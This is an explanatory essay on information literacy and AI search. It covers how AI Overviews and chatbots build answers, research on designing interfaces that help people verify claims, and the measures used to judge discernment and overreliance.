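# Information literacy as a design goal for AI search: how interfaces help people verify claims and weigh conflicting evidence

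## Information literacy and the way AI search answers a question

Information literacy is the ability to recognise a need for information and then to find, evaluate and use information that meets it. Librarians developed the idea for catalogues and databases, and later for search engines, all of which left most of the reading and judging to the person searching. An AI search system instead retrieves documents and answers the question with generated text based on them. The most common example is Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above the links on a results page. Chatbots such as ChatGPT do much the same when they search the web. Because software now does part of the judging out of the user's sight, some researchers have begun to treat information literacy as a goal for the designers of search interfaces as well as for teachers.

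### From "information literates" to the revisions of 2026

Paul Zurkowski, then president of the Information Industry Association, put the phrase "information literacy" into print in *The Information Service Environment Relationships and Priorities* (1974), a paper for the US National Commission on Libraries and Information Science. He described information literates as people "trained in the application of information resources to their work" and estimated that only a sixth of the US population understood the new routes to information, according to Social Thought Radio's *Paul Zurkowski*. Those routes included "information banks", large electronic databases from companies such as Standard and Poor's and the New York Times, according to *The Communications Revolution*, an account of the paper's background. Zurkowski urged the commission to aim for universal information literacy by 1984. The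 concept therefore began as a response to commercial technology that had come between readers and documents, so the present argument about AI search is less new than it can seem.

The American Library Association widened the idea of information literacy in 1989. The final report of its Presidential Committee on Information Literacy defines an information-literate person as someone who can recognise when they need information and can locate, evaluate and use it. Recognising the need comes first, and that order matters for chatbots because people often receive factual claims from them without looking for any.

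Academic librarians in the United States work from the *Framework for Information Literacy for Higher Education* (2015), which the Association of College and Research Libraries (ACRL) adopted in January 2016 to replace an older list of competency standards. It has six "frames", which are broad concepts such as Authority Is Constructed and Contextual, Searching as Strategic Exploration and Scholarship as Conversation. ACRL's *Framework for Information Literacy Appendices* defines information literacy to include the "reflective discovery of information", an understanding of how people produce and value information, and the use of information to create new knowledge and take part ethically in communities of learning. *The Framework's Next Chapter* (Miller, Ross and Maye), an interview with the leaders of the Framework's revision, gives a reason for preferring concepts to competencies: a student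 can mimic a skill without understanding the ideas behind it.

The 2018 definition from CILIP, the British professional body for librarians, is shorter and more civic. It centres on thinking critically and making "balanced judgements" about any information a person comes across, so that citizens can form informed views and participate fully in society.

Both organisations have revisited their texts. In *Revised Framework for Information Literacy for Higher Education*, Free (2026) announced that ACRL's board had approved a revised Framework on 2 September 2026. The task force behind it reviewed more than 200 articles, ran a survey and five focus groups, and expanded the document to address emerging technologies. Its leaders did not think that AI called for a new frame. Before the vote, Sara Miller told Maye that the existing concepts still seemed to give enough context for technologies like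 AI. She said the group was working AI into them through references and examples, with room for a new concept if AI later required one. *Articulating generative AI information literacy competencies*, a model for academic libraries, likewise fits its list of AI skills to the 2015 frames. In Britain, librarians have been gathering suggestions for a new definition through a public survey, the CILIP Information Literacy Group's *CILIP Definition of Information Literacy* (2026). When the survey opened, the 2018 wording was still the latest official definition.

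### Four abilities and three routines

Definitions this broad are hard to study, and research on search interfaces needs something narrower to observe. Four abilities matter most when someone uses a search system:

- Formulating a query: turning a need into words that bring back useful material, and changing the words when they do not.
- Evaluating a source: working out who produced a document, what they know about the subject and what they stand to gain.
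- Verifying a claim: checking a particular statement against evidence, including the document cited for it.
- Reconciling sources: deciding what to believe when documents disagree, which takes some sense of why they disagree.

The ACRL frame on searching corresponds to the query, and the frame on authority corresponds to the source. Scholarship as Conversation comes closest to covering how to reconcile conflicting evidence. No frame has verification in its title, perhaps because a student who finds a claim in a document usually already has its source.

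Teachers of online verification have condensed parts of information literacy into routines. Lateral reading means leaving a page to learn from other sources who is behind it and whether its claims hold up. Click restraint means scanning the snippets and site names on the whole results page before choosing a link. SIFT, developed by the digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield, has four steps: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. All three routines assume that the user has pages and links to move between.

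Scholars disagree about whether such abilities can be measured. In *A Framework for Assessing Information Literacy in Interactions with AI Chatbots*, Downes (2026) comments on a conference session about assessing chatbot users on variables such as prompting strategy, trust in the AI and critical evaluation. Downes asks whether variables are suitable at all, since using them assumes that literacy follows laws with values that can be defined and measured. Miller similarly argues that the Framework's concepts are habits of mind that develop over time and are hard to assess. The objection is stronger against a single literacy score than against a count of what people did, such as whether they opened a source or caught a wrong answer.

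### How the system makes an answer

Most AI search systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes its answer from documents fetched for the question. Sundin (2025), in *Theorising notions of searching, (re)sources and evaluation*, simplifies this to two steps, in which the system creates search terms and then summarises the content of the top links. A fuller account has six stages: the question, rewriting, retrieval, selection, generation and citation. An everyday health question shows what can happen at each stage.

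Suppose a 68-year-old woman who takes blood pressure tablets types "does magnesium help you sleep", without mentioning her age or the tablets. A language model rewrites her question as one or more search queries, perhaps "magnesium supplement insomnia trial" and "magnesium sleep benefits". The second query leans towards pages that favour the supplement, and she may never see that the system used it.

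A search engine then matches the queries against its index, which holds only part of the web, and ranks the results. The software selects a handful of passages from these results and adds them to the language model's input. A passage is often much shorter than the page it came from. If a medical site describes the benefit in its second paragraph and warns about interactions with medicines in its ninth, the selected passages can include the benefit but omit the warning.

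The model then generates the answer, a word or part of a word at a time, from the question and the selected passages. It also draws on patterns from its training, and the method doesn't guarantee that every sentence will match a passage. The model can merge two cautious findings into a confident one. Some systems have the model produce citations as it writes, while others match finished sentences to passages afterwards. Either way, a citation shows that the system has associated a sentence with a page, but not that the page supports the sentence.

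Some systems search several times before answering, using the results of each round to frame the next queries. A chatbot can also answer from the model alone, in which case the user has no retrieved document to inspect.

### The same question through a list of links

With an ordinary results page, the woman would have had more to do. She might see a hospital's advice page, a shop that sells magnesium, a newspaper feature, a forum thread and the abstract of a research review. The search engine's indexing and ranking affect what she sees, but she picks which pages to open. She can notice that the shop's page is the most enthusiastic and that the hospital disagrees with it, and if she reads far enough she may find the warning about medicines. This doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because a hurried reader can click the first link and believe it.

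The AI might answer in one paragraph that magnesium may modestly improve sleep in some people, with three small links at the end. This is quicker than piecing together an answer herself, and the result could well be more accurate. The table shows who makes each judgement along the way.

| Judgement | List of links | AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| What to ask | User | User |
| Which search terms to use | User | System, from the user's wording |
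| Which pages to read | User, from a ranked list | System |
| Whether a publisher deserves trust | User | System's selection, unless the user opens the links |
| What the pages amount to together | User | System |
| Whether the summary matches its sources | Does not arise | User |
| Whether the answer fits her own case | User | User |
| Whether to look further | User | User |

The system takes over most of the tasks in the middle of the table. Checking a summary against its sources is new work, which hardly existed when the user read the sources herself and summarized them in her head. She still has to judge whether the answer fits her own case, but this becomes harder because short summaries tend to leave out the details she needs, such as who took part in the trials and what other medicines they were taking.

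### How often people meet AI answers

Google now returns an AI Overview for most health queries. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries across 243 countries in 2024 and 2025, collecting 2.8 million results. Because the queries did not change, any difference had to come from Google rather than from how people phrase their searches. AI Overviews reached 7 countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025. In the United States, the share of queries returning one rose from 42% to 67%. Worldwide in 2025, the share was 58% for health queries and 65% for general knowledge, but only 13% for shopping.

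The wording of a query also made a large difference. AI answers appeared for 60% of questions, 37% of statements, and 12% of searches for a particular website. Someone who types a full question is therefore more likely to get an AI answer than someone who types keywords on the same subject, though few users can know that their phrasing affects the kind of result they receive.

The sharpest change was in Covid queries, of which Google answered about 1% with AI in 2024 and 66% in 2025. Aral and colleagues link the jump to the change of US administration and its stance on moderating misinformation, an inference based on timing. The citation figures are more troubling for anyone who wants to check an answer, because only 50% of AI answers on Covid included references, compared with 92% on other subjects.

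These percentages measure exposure, not how many people read or believed the overviews. The team drew its queries from nine collections of real searches, some devoted to topics such as Covid or shopping, so the averages may not match those for Google's everyday searches. Aral and colleagues cite estimates that Google handles about 16 billion searches a day and that in August 2025 it had 92% of all AI search traffic, against 8% for ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and four other chatbots combined. Some countries, including France, Turkey and China, received no AI Overviews in either year. Elsewhere, most people encounter AI search on the Google results page they already used.

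### Searching for content instead of sources

Sundin argues, in part, that generated answers arrived in search gradually. Google Search began in 1998 as a way of finding documents, with its "ten blue links". In 2012 it added panels of facts beside the results, and in 2016 it added extracts from pages above them, so people could read a pancake recipe without visiting its source. Generated answers look to users like another step in this process. Sundin considers the technical change much larger, because the earlier features showed material with an identifiable origin, while a language model produces new text.

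To explain how AI changes search, Sundin uses a distinction that the information scientist Brian Vickery drew in 1961. Someone who asks the height of Mount Everest can be given either the volume and page of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* where it appears or the height itself. Vickery limited the study of retrieval to replies that point to a source, whereas AI search gives the answer directly. Readers can judge the encyclopaedia by its reputation, but they will find it hard to judge a figure alone unless they already know the subject. For example, Sundin's article prints the height as 9,002 feet, about 20,000 feet too low, and nothing in the sentence would alert a reader who had never heard of Everest to the error.

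Generated answers also make evaluation harder. Patrick Wilson, whose 1983 book on "cognitive authority" asked why people believe what others tell them, named three grounds for trusting a text: its author, its publication history, and whether its content seems plausible given what the reader knows. A generated text has no author with intentions and no publication history, so readers can judge it only by its plausibility, and a fluent summary is likely to seem plausible whether or not it is right. Sundin adds that when a system retrieves and summarises pages, it takes over evaluating sources as well as ranking them, and people who rely on it may gradually lose the ability to evaluate sources themselves.

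Sundin's argument casts some doubt on ACRL's confidence that its existing concepts will serve, but it is a conceptual analysis with no measurements. Sundin calls it "reasonable to assume" that many users will stop at the summary, and the loss of skill is a prediction. The argument is strongest for chatbots that answer without retrieval. When an answer has citations, Wilson's first two grounds still apply to the cited pages, because anyone can look up each page's publisher and history, but they don't apply to the summary itself. The concept of authority therefore still works, as Miller and Ross maintain, but users have less reason to apply it. They had to choose a source to get an answer from a page of links, whereas an AI overview gives them an answer first and makes choosing a source an extra task.

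### Claims that nobody asked for

All of this concerns people who know they are looking something up, but much of what people learn from chatbots reaches them in other ways. In *WILDCLAIMS*, Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025) examined 3,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million real exchanges with ChatGPT, after setting aside those about mathematics and coding. Users openly sought information in only 33.5% of their messages. Creative writing accounted for 18.8% and editing for 15.8%.

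The researchers used two automatic methods to extract factual claims from ChatGPT's 7,587 responses. The methods produced 121,905 claims in total, but both ran on the same responses, so one statement can be counted twice. Many factual claims, such as the researchers' example "cows drink water", need no checking. Two of the researchers therefore judged a sample of 200 claims by hand, with a third settling disagreements, and marked a claim as check-worthy if it needed verification against an outside source. They found 40% of the sampled claims check-worthy under one extraction method and 64% under the other.

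Joko and colleagues estimated how many conversations contain at least one such claim by multiplying these shares by the proportion of conversations in which each method had found any claim at all. The results were 45.1% × 40% = 18% and 79% × 64% = 51%. The true figures are probably higher, because the calculation assumes at most one claim per conversation, while the average was 10 by one method and 30 by the other. Using automatic classifiers instead of the hand-marked sample raised the estimate to as much as 76%, though the classifiers agreed only moderately with the human judges. The range from 18% to 76% shows how much the estimate depends on what counts as a claim worth checking. A check-worthy claim may also be true, and they did not measure how often ChatGPT was wrong.

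In one of their examples, a user asked for a mock lawsuit over a punch in an Ontario park, and ChatGPT supplied one that cited a Torture Act which does not exist. Another user asked for a story about English knights in fourteenth-century Japan and received assertions about a samurai code of honour in that period as background. Neither had asked a factual question. Under the 1989 definition, information literacy starts when a person recognises a need for information, and these users had little reason to recognise one. An interface that offers help with checking only after a factual question would not have offered it to either of them.

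## Making literacy a goal of search design

Searching as learning is a research field that studies what people learn while they search. It gave rise to the idea that search systems could build information literacy themselves, instead of leaving the job to librarians and teachers. The field's main proposals are older than AI overviews, and recent work on AI search builds on them.

### Changing the system as well as the searcher

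*Towards searching as a learning process* (Rieh, Collins-Thompson and colleagues, 2016) reviewed research on how students search. It covered studies of "searching to learn", or how students use search engines for assignments, and of "learning to search", or how they acquire search skills, which falls under information literacy. In much of this research, students struggled to find good keywords, seldom looked past the first few results and thought that searching was easy.

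Rieh and colleagues looked at search systems, whereas others had usually concluded that students needed better skills. A ranked list of links encourages people to pick a relevant page quickly and move on, which becomes a habit. This works for looking up a fact, but gives little help to someone who has to compare perspectives or decide which of several documents to believe.

They also found that librarians' courses mostly introduced library resources, while students started their assignments on the open web, and that schoolteachers had little training in teaching web search. Help inside the search engine would at least reach students where they were already working.

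Rieh and colleagues proposed building an information literacy tool into the search system. It would draw on guided inquiry, a teaching method in which students start from an open question and work through stages of exploring, gathering and sharing. The tool might prompt students with critical questions, help them track their progress towards a goal and let them tag what they found. It would aim to improve critical thinking more than search technique. The proposal was a research agenda, and it left open which features would work and whether using them would make students more critical.

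One study in the review suggests why ordinary engineering measures might miss the benefit. Vakkari and Huuskonen followed medical students who searched a biomedical database for a course assignment. Students who put more effort into searching got less precise results (a smaller share of the documents they retrieved was relevant), but they did better on the assignment. An engineer judging the system by precision would have rated these students' searches as worse. The finding is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that a less precise search engine would help anyone learn more.

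### How a confident page discourages questions

In *Knowledge-Context in Search Systems*, Smith and Rieh (2019) gave the idea a more definite mechanism. They use "knowledge-context" to mean the information about information that helps a searcher make sense of a results page and the documents it links to. Bibliographic context, such as a document's author, publisher and original date, stays fixed after publication. Inferential context concerns how the document relates to others, such as who has cited it, what else its author has written and whether later work contradicts it. For the woman asking about magnesium and sleep, the name of the hospital that published an advice page is bibliographic context, while a newer review that overturns the trial cited on that page is inferential context.

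Knowledge-context matters because it can lead to information-literate actions, which are observable acts of comparing, evaluating or differentiating between sources. Smith and Rieh describe an information-literate searcher as someone who tends to ask who made a statement, when they made it, how others have used it and how it compares with statements elsewhere. Their argument about why so few people do this runs as follows:

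1. Search companies design results pages to give users confidence, with a prominent answer and little information about where it came from.
2. Because the answers are usually good, people come to use the search engine as an external memory, much as married couples divide up what each of them remembers.
3. A confident user has no particular reason to ask who said something, and a sparse page contains few cues, such as an unfamiliar publisher or an old date, that might raise the question.
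4. Checking then seems to cost time and effort for little return, so the user skips it.
5. People with weak information literacy lose most, because they are the least likely to start checking unprompted.

Psychological research supports the second step fairly well. Smith and Rieh describe an experiment by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner in which people typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who expected the computer to erase the statements remembered them better than those who expected it to save them. Fisher and colleagues found that people who had searched the web overestimated their own knowledge of subjects covered on the web, even when the search had returned nothing.

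There is less evidence for the remedy of putting more context on the page. Smith and Rieh leave the question of which kinds of context motivate people to check information for future research. They also cite studies of American students who rarely evaluated sources even though they had learned how to do it and why it mattered, so some people evidently need more than a cue to check.

The argument predates AI overviews but applies more strongly to them, because an overview merges material from several publishers into a single answer. Aral and colleagues found Covid answers that had no references, and these gave readers almost no bibliographic context.

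One design Smith and Rieh point to is a label for online news, modelled on food nutrition labels, with scores for qualities such as factuality, readability, emotion and controversy. Another is SearchAssist, an experimental interface in which people sorted saved results under their own labels while preparing an essay. Participants used the saved list more than any other feature except the search box and the results, and they said it affected how they planned their work and told sources apart.

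### Nudges, boosts and scaffolding

Designers who want to change how people search can use a nudge, a boost or scaffolding, and their choice affects what users retain after the feature is removed.

A nudge is a change to the interface that steers behaviour without restricting choice or teaching a skill. For example, *From Tool to Teacher* (Elsweiler, 2026) reports that some studies have found people type longer and more specific queries when the search box is larger. Nudges are useful for people in a hurry because they can work without being noticed or understood. But because a nudge doesn't teach a skill, people shouldn't be expected to keep typing longer queries on a site with a small box. A nudge can also be manipulative if the company conceals it or uses it for its own ends.

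A boost is meant to strengthen the user's competence. For example, a search engine might show a tip explaining that a shop has a financial interest in what it says about its products and suggesting that the user look for a source without one. Someone who understands the tip can apply it later on a different search engine. Boosts require more attention than nudges, and Elsweiler describes their record in search as mixed.

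Scaffolding is support that is fitted to a learner's level and withdrawn as their skill grows. In one of Elsweiler's hypothetical designs, someone asks whether veganism is healthy. The system asks whether they mean long-term health, nutrients or weight loss, then prompts them to compare sources and look for expert consensus. As their queries and evaluations improve over later sessions, the system prompts them less often.

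That last step is difficult to build. The system has to estimate a person's ability from their behaviour, which requires data collected over time, and it can easily withdraw support too early or too late. Support may also change how people search without helping them learn more, as scaffolding did in an experiment by Câmara and colleagues that Elsweiler cites.

### Seven teaching frameworks applied to five features

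Elsweiler uses nudging, boosting and scaffolding as the first three of seven frameworks for assessing search features. The other four come from education:

- Cognitive apprenticeship: an expert makes their thinking visible, coaches the learner and gradually hands over the work.
- Self-regulated learning: learners plan, monitor and review their own progress.
- Instructional feedback: learners find out what they are aiming for, how they are doing and what to try next.
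- Heutagogy, or self-determined learning: learners decide what to learn, how to learn it and how much help they want.

Elsweiler then works through two searches, one to check the common claim that coffee stunts growth and one on the more open question of whether to become vegan. The features range from query completion, which suggests searches as the user types, to a planning agent, which breaks a question into steps and alternates between reasoning and actions such as searching the web. The table gives Elsweiler's ratings of how much each feature supports each kind of teaching.

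| Framework | Query completion | Source labels | Clarifying questions | Chat with memory | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging | Strong | Strong | Partial | None | None |
| Boosting | None | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Scaffolding | None | None | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Cognitive apprenticeship | None | None | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| Self-regulated learning | None | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong |
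| Instructional feedback | None | None | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Heutagogy | None | Partial | None | Strong | Partial |

Query completion does worst because it steers people towards popular wordings, including slanted ones such as "why veganism is bad", and gives them no reason to think about the slant. Source labels such as "Highly Cited" also work mainly as nudges. They could act as boosts for people who know what the labels mean and where they come from, but search engines rarely explain this beside the result.

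When a user asks "Should I go vegan?", a chatbot can respond by asking whether they care most about health, ethics or the environment. This shows how a careful searcher would divide up the question, a habit the user could adopt. A planning agent that displays its steps shows more of the process, since the user can watch it define the coffee claim, find studies and compare them. But in the design Elsweiler examines, users can't change the agent's plan, and they may just wait for the answer.

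The ratings are one researcher's judgements, based on imagined searches without any users, and some are generous. Elsweiler rates clarifying questions "strong" for scaffolding, although the paper's definition of scaffolding includes support that fades as the user improves, and nothing in the example fades. Source labels are rated "partial" for heutagogy, although they give users no control, according to the accompanying discussion. The frameworks also don't account for errors. Elsweiler acknowledges that AI systems can invent facts and reason inconsistently, and an agent that shows users bad reasoning could teach them to reason badly.

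The boosting row is the most revealing because no feature is rated above "partial". Boosting is the framework most directly concerned with leaving users more capable, so by this assessment little in even the newest features is designed to do that.

### The case for letting the system judge

Many search engineers would reject literacy as a design goal. In what Smith and Rieh call the answer-centric view, the best search system accurately compares and evaluates sources for the user. On this view, people search to get something done, so time spent examining publishers is wasted. If users feel they have to check, the engineers still need to improve the system.

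The engineers' case has considerable merit. People don't need training in source evaluation to find the nearest café. Software can read far more pages than a person would, and people already rely on doctors and encyclopaedias whose work they can't verify. The evidence that trained students seldom check sources also supports the engineers' case, because a system that is safe only when people check will often be unsafe.

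Better accuracy also makes checking harder to justify. Suppose checking an answer takes three minutes and always exposes a mistake if there is one. If one answer in ten is wrong, a user who checks everything spends an average of 30 minutes for each mistake she finds. If one in a hundred is wrong, she spends five hours. She could then reasonably stop checking routine answers, but not an answer about her blood pressure tablets.

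The answer-centric view is weakest where there is no neutral basis for comparison. In *Navigating media and information literacy in the age of AI*, Sundin imagines a student with an assignment on Taiwan. In January 2025, the English Wikipedia described Taiwan as a country in East Asia, while the Mandarin edition described it as part of China, and both gave references. Even if a search system retrieved information more accurately, presenting only one description as fact would favor one political position, and the student might not learn that there was a choice.

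A correct answer may be enough for someone checking opening hours, but a student writing an essay also needs to remember the material and understand how its parts fit together. Researchers now often discuss this problem under the name "friction". According to the *Report on CHIIR 2026 Workshop on Generative AI and Academic Search* (2026), friction was a popular topic at the workshop, and participants wanted systems that keep people doing the thinking that matters for learning, even when it is uncomfortable.

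Smith and Rieh argue that designers could add context to a precise and easy system without giving up fast answers or getting in the way of simple tasks. Elsweiler is less optimistic and expects prompts and scaffolds to increase mental effort and slow people down, at least for a while. How much extra effort and delay is worthwhile depends on the stakes, how reliable the system is for that kind of question, and what the person wants from the search. The system can estimate some of this, but it can't easily distinguish a casual question about magnesium from one asked by a patient who is about to buy some.

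### Whose responsibility it is

Other critics, including the information researchers Jutta Haider and Olof Sundin, share the worry about uncritical searching but argue that literacy programmes shift responsibility from institutions and platforms to individuals. A company chooses the index, the ranking and the passages that go into an AI answer, and it profits from the result. If a user believes a wrong answer, treating the problem as one of literacy makes it look like her failure to evaluate the answer, although she never saw most of the choices that produced it.

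Haider and Sundin also argue, in *Information literacy challenges in digital culture*, that critically assessing information can itself help create ignorance and doubt. Sundin describes interviews with people in their late teens, some of whom thought being critical meant believing nothing they had not seen for themselves. Under that rule, they would distrust universities and established newspapers as readily as an anonymous video, and would have to judge claims by content alone. Sundin proposes teaching which sources deserve trust, and why, alongside how to question them.

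Building literacy into search partly answers the objection about responsibility, because it gives the company some of the work. Rieh and colleagues began by shifting attention from students' failings to the design of systems. Elsweiler replies that the two aims are compatible, because companies can help users become more discerning, and governments and companies can also make platforms less manipulative. This is reasonable, but a company could still add an inexpensive search tip and leave its ranking unchanged.

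Britain has tried to put the duty on providers more formally. In *How to promote Media Literacy* (2026), the communications regulator Ofcom asks online services, including search engines and AI chatbots, to adopt and publish a policy of "media literacy by design". It expects chatbots to visibly cite reliable sources, and asks all services to evaluate the effects of their design choices and publish what they find. The law requires Ofcom to issue such recommendations but doesn't oblige companies to follow them. Before revising the recommendations in 2029, Ofcom plans to report on how far companies have followed them.

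The Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity that works on online safety, criticised the "limited ambition" of the draft. Ofcom's own research is another reason for caution, because it found that few people use the tools platforms already offer for managing what they see, and most leave default settings alone. A visible citation has a similar weakness, because even when the company provides one, the user still has to open it and read the page.

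### Four meanings of success

People who agree that an interface should support literacy can still define success differently. Four outcomes are common, and a design can achieve one without the others.

The simplest outcome is a correct answer now. If the woman asking about magnesium ends up with an accurate belief about sleep and her tablets, the search has worked, whether or not she checked anything. This outcome matters most to her on the day, but it can come entirely from a more accurate system, in which case it is no evidence of her literacy.

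Better checking behaviour is closer to information literacy itself. Researchers can count whether people open cited pages, compare publishers or search again in different words. But more checking is not always better, because someone can open five pages and learn nothing from them, or spend ten minutes confirming a trivial fact.

Calibrated trust means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. This requires knowing which answers to doubt, so the right overall level of trust is not enough. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user accepts 80 of the answers at random. The user's acceptance rate matches the chatbot's accuracy, but on average the user will have accepted 16 of the 20 wrong answers.

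The most demanding goal is to teach people skills they keep when they no longer have the tool. To test for this, researchers have to remove the feature, ideally wait a few weeks, and give people new material. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI made people believe less misinformation but did not build a lasting ability to recognise it. Bink (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, tested a chatbot that coached people in evaluating information. The chatbot prompted people to reflect but did not significantly improve their answers.

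Which of these outcomes matter depends on which of the three kinds of design is being tested. A nudge can succeed by improving people's answers or checking while they use it, even if it teaches them nothing. A boost is meant to build lasting skill, so a test that ends while the tip is still on the screen can't show that the boost worked.

### Discernment

A programme that encourages doubt can make people reject more false claims simply by making them reject more of everything. Discernment accounts for this by measuring the difference between how often a person rejects false claims and how often they reject true ones.

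Suppose that, without a new checking tool, people reject 60% of false claims and 20% of true ones. With the tool, they reject more of the false claims (75%) but also more of the true ones (35%).

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| False claims rejected | 60% | 75% |
| True claims rejected | 20% | 35% |
| Discernment | 40 points | 40 points |

The tool has made people more suspicious but no better at telling true claims from false ones. A study that tested only false claims would have reported a 15-point gain.

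Whether this suspicion does any harm depends on how common false claims are. In a test with 50 true and 50 false claims, people judge 70 correctly with or without the tool. But if only 10 claims in 100 are false, which is more like using a fairly reliable AI search system, people without the tool correctly reject 6 false claims and accept 72 true ones, for a total of 78. With the tool, they reject 7.5 and accept 58.5 on average, for a total of only 66. The tool leaves their discernment unchanged but makes them worse informed, which an experiment with equal numbers of true and false claims would not detect.

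Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying decisions under uncertainty, leads to the same conclusion. It separates sensitivity, which is how well someone tells two kinds of item apart, from response bias, which is their general tendency to give one answer. In the example, the standard measure of sensitivity falls only slightly, from 1.09 to 1.06, while response bias shifts by 0.44 towards rejection.

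*Beyond Belief* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models. Most of the methods it tested for making models less susceptible to misinformation changed response bias more than the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Several interventions, including a message unrelated to the claims, made one Llama model clearly more sceptical but left that ability almost unchanged. The results may not apply to people, but they show that general suspicion can easily be mistaken for better judgement.

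Many studies calculate discernment from ratings instead of yes-or-no decisions. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026), which concerns news images used out of context, asked people to rate each post's credibility on a five-point scale and subtracted the average rating for misleading posts from the average for accurate ones. The first round used only two posts of each kind, so one unusually convincing misleading post could have noticeably changed the scores.

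Two reasonable measures of the same data can disagree. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), people read a briefing on the strategies behind misinformation and then rated true and false claims on a seven-point scale. The full briefing raised the chance that someone would rate a true claim above a false one, by any margin, from 76% to 80% (guessing would give 50%). But the average gap between the ratings widened by only 0.23 points, and the briefings did not differ significantly on that measure. When a language model did the rating, the same briefing widened the gap by 1.29 points, so designers who test a literacy feature on simulated users may badly overestimate how much it will help real people.

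### Catching wrong answers, and weaker evidence

Researchers often place wrong answers, called seeded errors, in an interface to see whether users catch them. This shows what people do with a fluent answer on the screen, which their discernment on a list of claims doesn't show. Accepting a seeded error is a direct sign of overreliance. In a study of the magnesium question, researchers might alter the AI answer to say that the supplement is safe with every blood pressure medicine, while leaving the warning on the cited page. They can then record whether people open the page, notice the contradiction and reach the right answer.

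Planting errors in search answers works as a test because the researchers know where the mistakes are. The test also needs correct answers, since otherwise a participant who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Its main limitation is realism. People who know they are in an experiment may be more alert than usual, and experiments often contain more errors than a good search system would produce. A planted falsehood may also be easier to spot than the overstated summaries that AI search can produce.

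Search companies have far more data than any experiment, but most of it measures what researchers want to know only indirectly. A click on a citation shows that someone opened a page, but not whether they read it or compared it with the answer. Time spent reading is just as ambiguous. Rieh and colleagues cite research in which experts spent less time on each page than novices, perhaps because they could judge it faster. They also report that the records of someone struggling can look much like those of someone doing well. One study estimated that 56% of the user identifiers in a search log covered more than one person, so what looks like one person improving over time may be the combined activity of several members of a household.

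Researchers also commonly use website ratings as a proxy, averaging publishers' reliability scores across the sites each person visits. This can help describe the habits of large groups, but a respected newspaper can be wrong about a particular claim, or be right and still not support the sentence that cites it. A careful reader might also lower her average by visiting an unreliable site to find out where a rumour began.

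Surveys cost even less to run, but they can measure intentions rather than habits. *Closing the Motivation Gap*, for example, asked people how likely they were to use reverse image search when they browse the news.

Asking people how information-literate they are is an even weaker measure. Rieh and colleagues found that, when tested, students who are confident in their search skills turn out to have overestimated what they know. The people with the largest gaps may be the least able to report them. Self-ratings are especially unsuitable for judging a search interface, because searching inflates people's sense of their knowledge. If an AI overview makes finding an answer feel effortless, users may rate their literacy more highly after using it, even if they checked less than before.

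## Asking the question: queries and prompts

The wording of a question limits which pages a person can judge and which passages an AI search system can summarise, because both can use only what the search retrieves. People's existing beliefs, and the vocabulary of whatever they have just been reading, also enter a search most easily through its wording.

### Data voids

A search for "basketball" returns a vast number of pages, while a search for the name of a Texas town with 500 residents returns very few. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) uses the term "data void" for searches where the relevant material is limited, missing or deeply problematic. Most data voids do no harm because hardly anyone searches for those words. They can become harmful when someone creates content to fill the void and then directs people to that search.

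Suppose a supplement seller invents the phrase "magnesium sleep reset", publishes a dozen pages about it and urges podcast listeners to look it up. Listeners who do will see only the seller's claims on the first page of results, because nobody else has had a reason to use the phrase. Few will look further. Golebiewski and boyd report that fewer than 3% of Bing queries lead to a second page of results.

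In November 2017, after a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, users of Twitter and Reddit tried to link the town and the gunman's name with the left-wing movement Antifa before much reliable material about either was available. Within hours, Newsweek ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search results pages cut off the attribution. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that he had typed "black on white crime" into Google and found the website of a white supremacist group. Almost nobody outside such groups used the phrase, so their pages had little competition in the search results.

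Deleting bad pages leaves the gap open for new ones, so Golebiewski and boyd argue that somebody has to publish good pages to fill it. Google has also tried warnings. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media three times, in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. In the first round, 301 queries (about 0.02%) produced a banner warning that the results might not include reliable information. In the last round none did, although the websites in the results had hardly improved. A model the team trained to recognise low-quality results found 29 to 58 times as many data voids as Google had marked.

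The banners were also erratic while they lasted. When the team repeated the 301 queries every few hours in June 2024, the set of queries that produced a banner changed almost every time. Queries restricted to a single website never produced one, even when the website was notorious for conspiracy theories.

Robertson and colleagues studied ordinary results pages and left AI search to future work. An AI system that draws on the same index could write its answer from the same few pages, and a fluent paragraph would make it harder for readers to notice how few pages it used.

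### Searching to check false news

Media literacy guides commonly tell people to search online when they doubt a story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found that searching can make people more likely to believe a false story. They ran five experiments in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021, using popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites. A panel of professional fact-checkers judged whether each article's central claim was true. Participants judged the same articles, with or without instructions to search first.

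The table shows how many percentage points searching added to the share of verdicts that an article was true. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Study | Comparison | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1* |
| 3 | As study 2, with the same articles months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
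| 4 | Same people before and after searching, Covid articles | +6.7 | +3.0* |
| 5 | Two groups, Google search required | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In the first study, this means people believed false articles about 36% of the time instead of about 30%. In the second, after searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their verdict to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed an article changed theirs to false.

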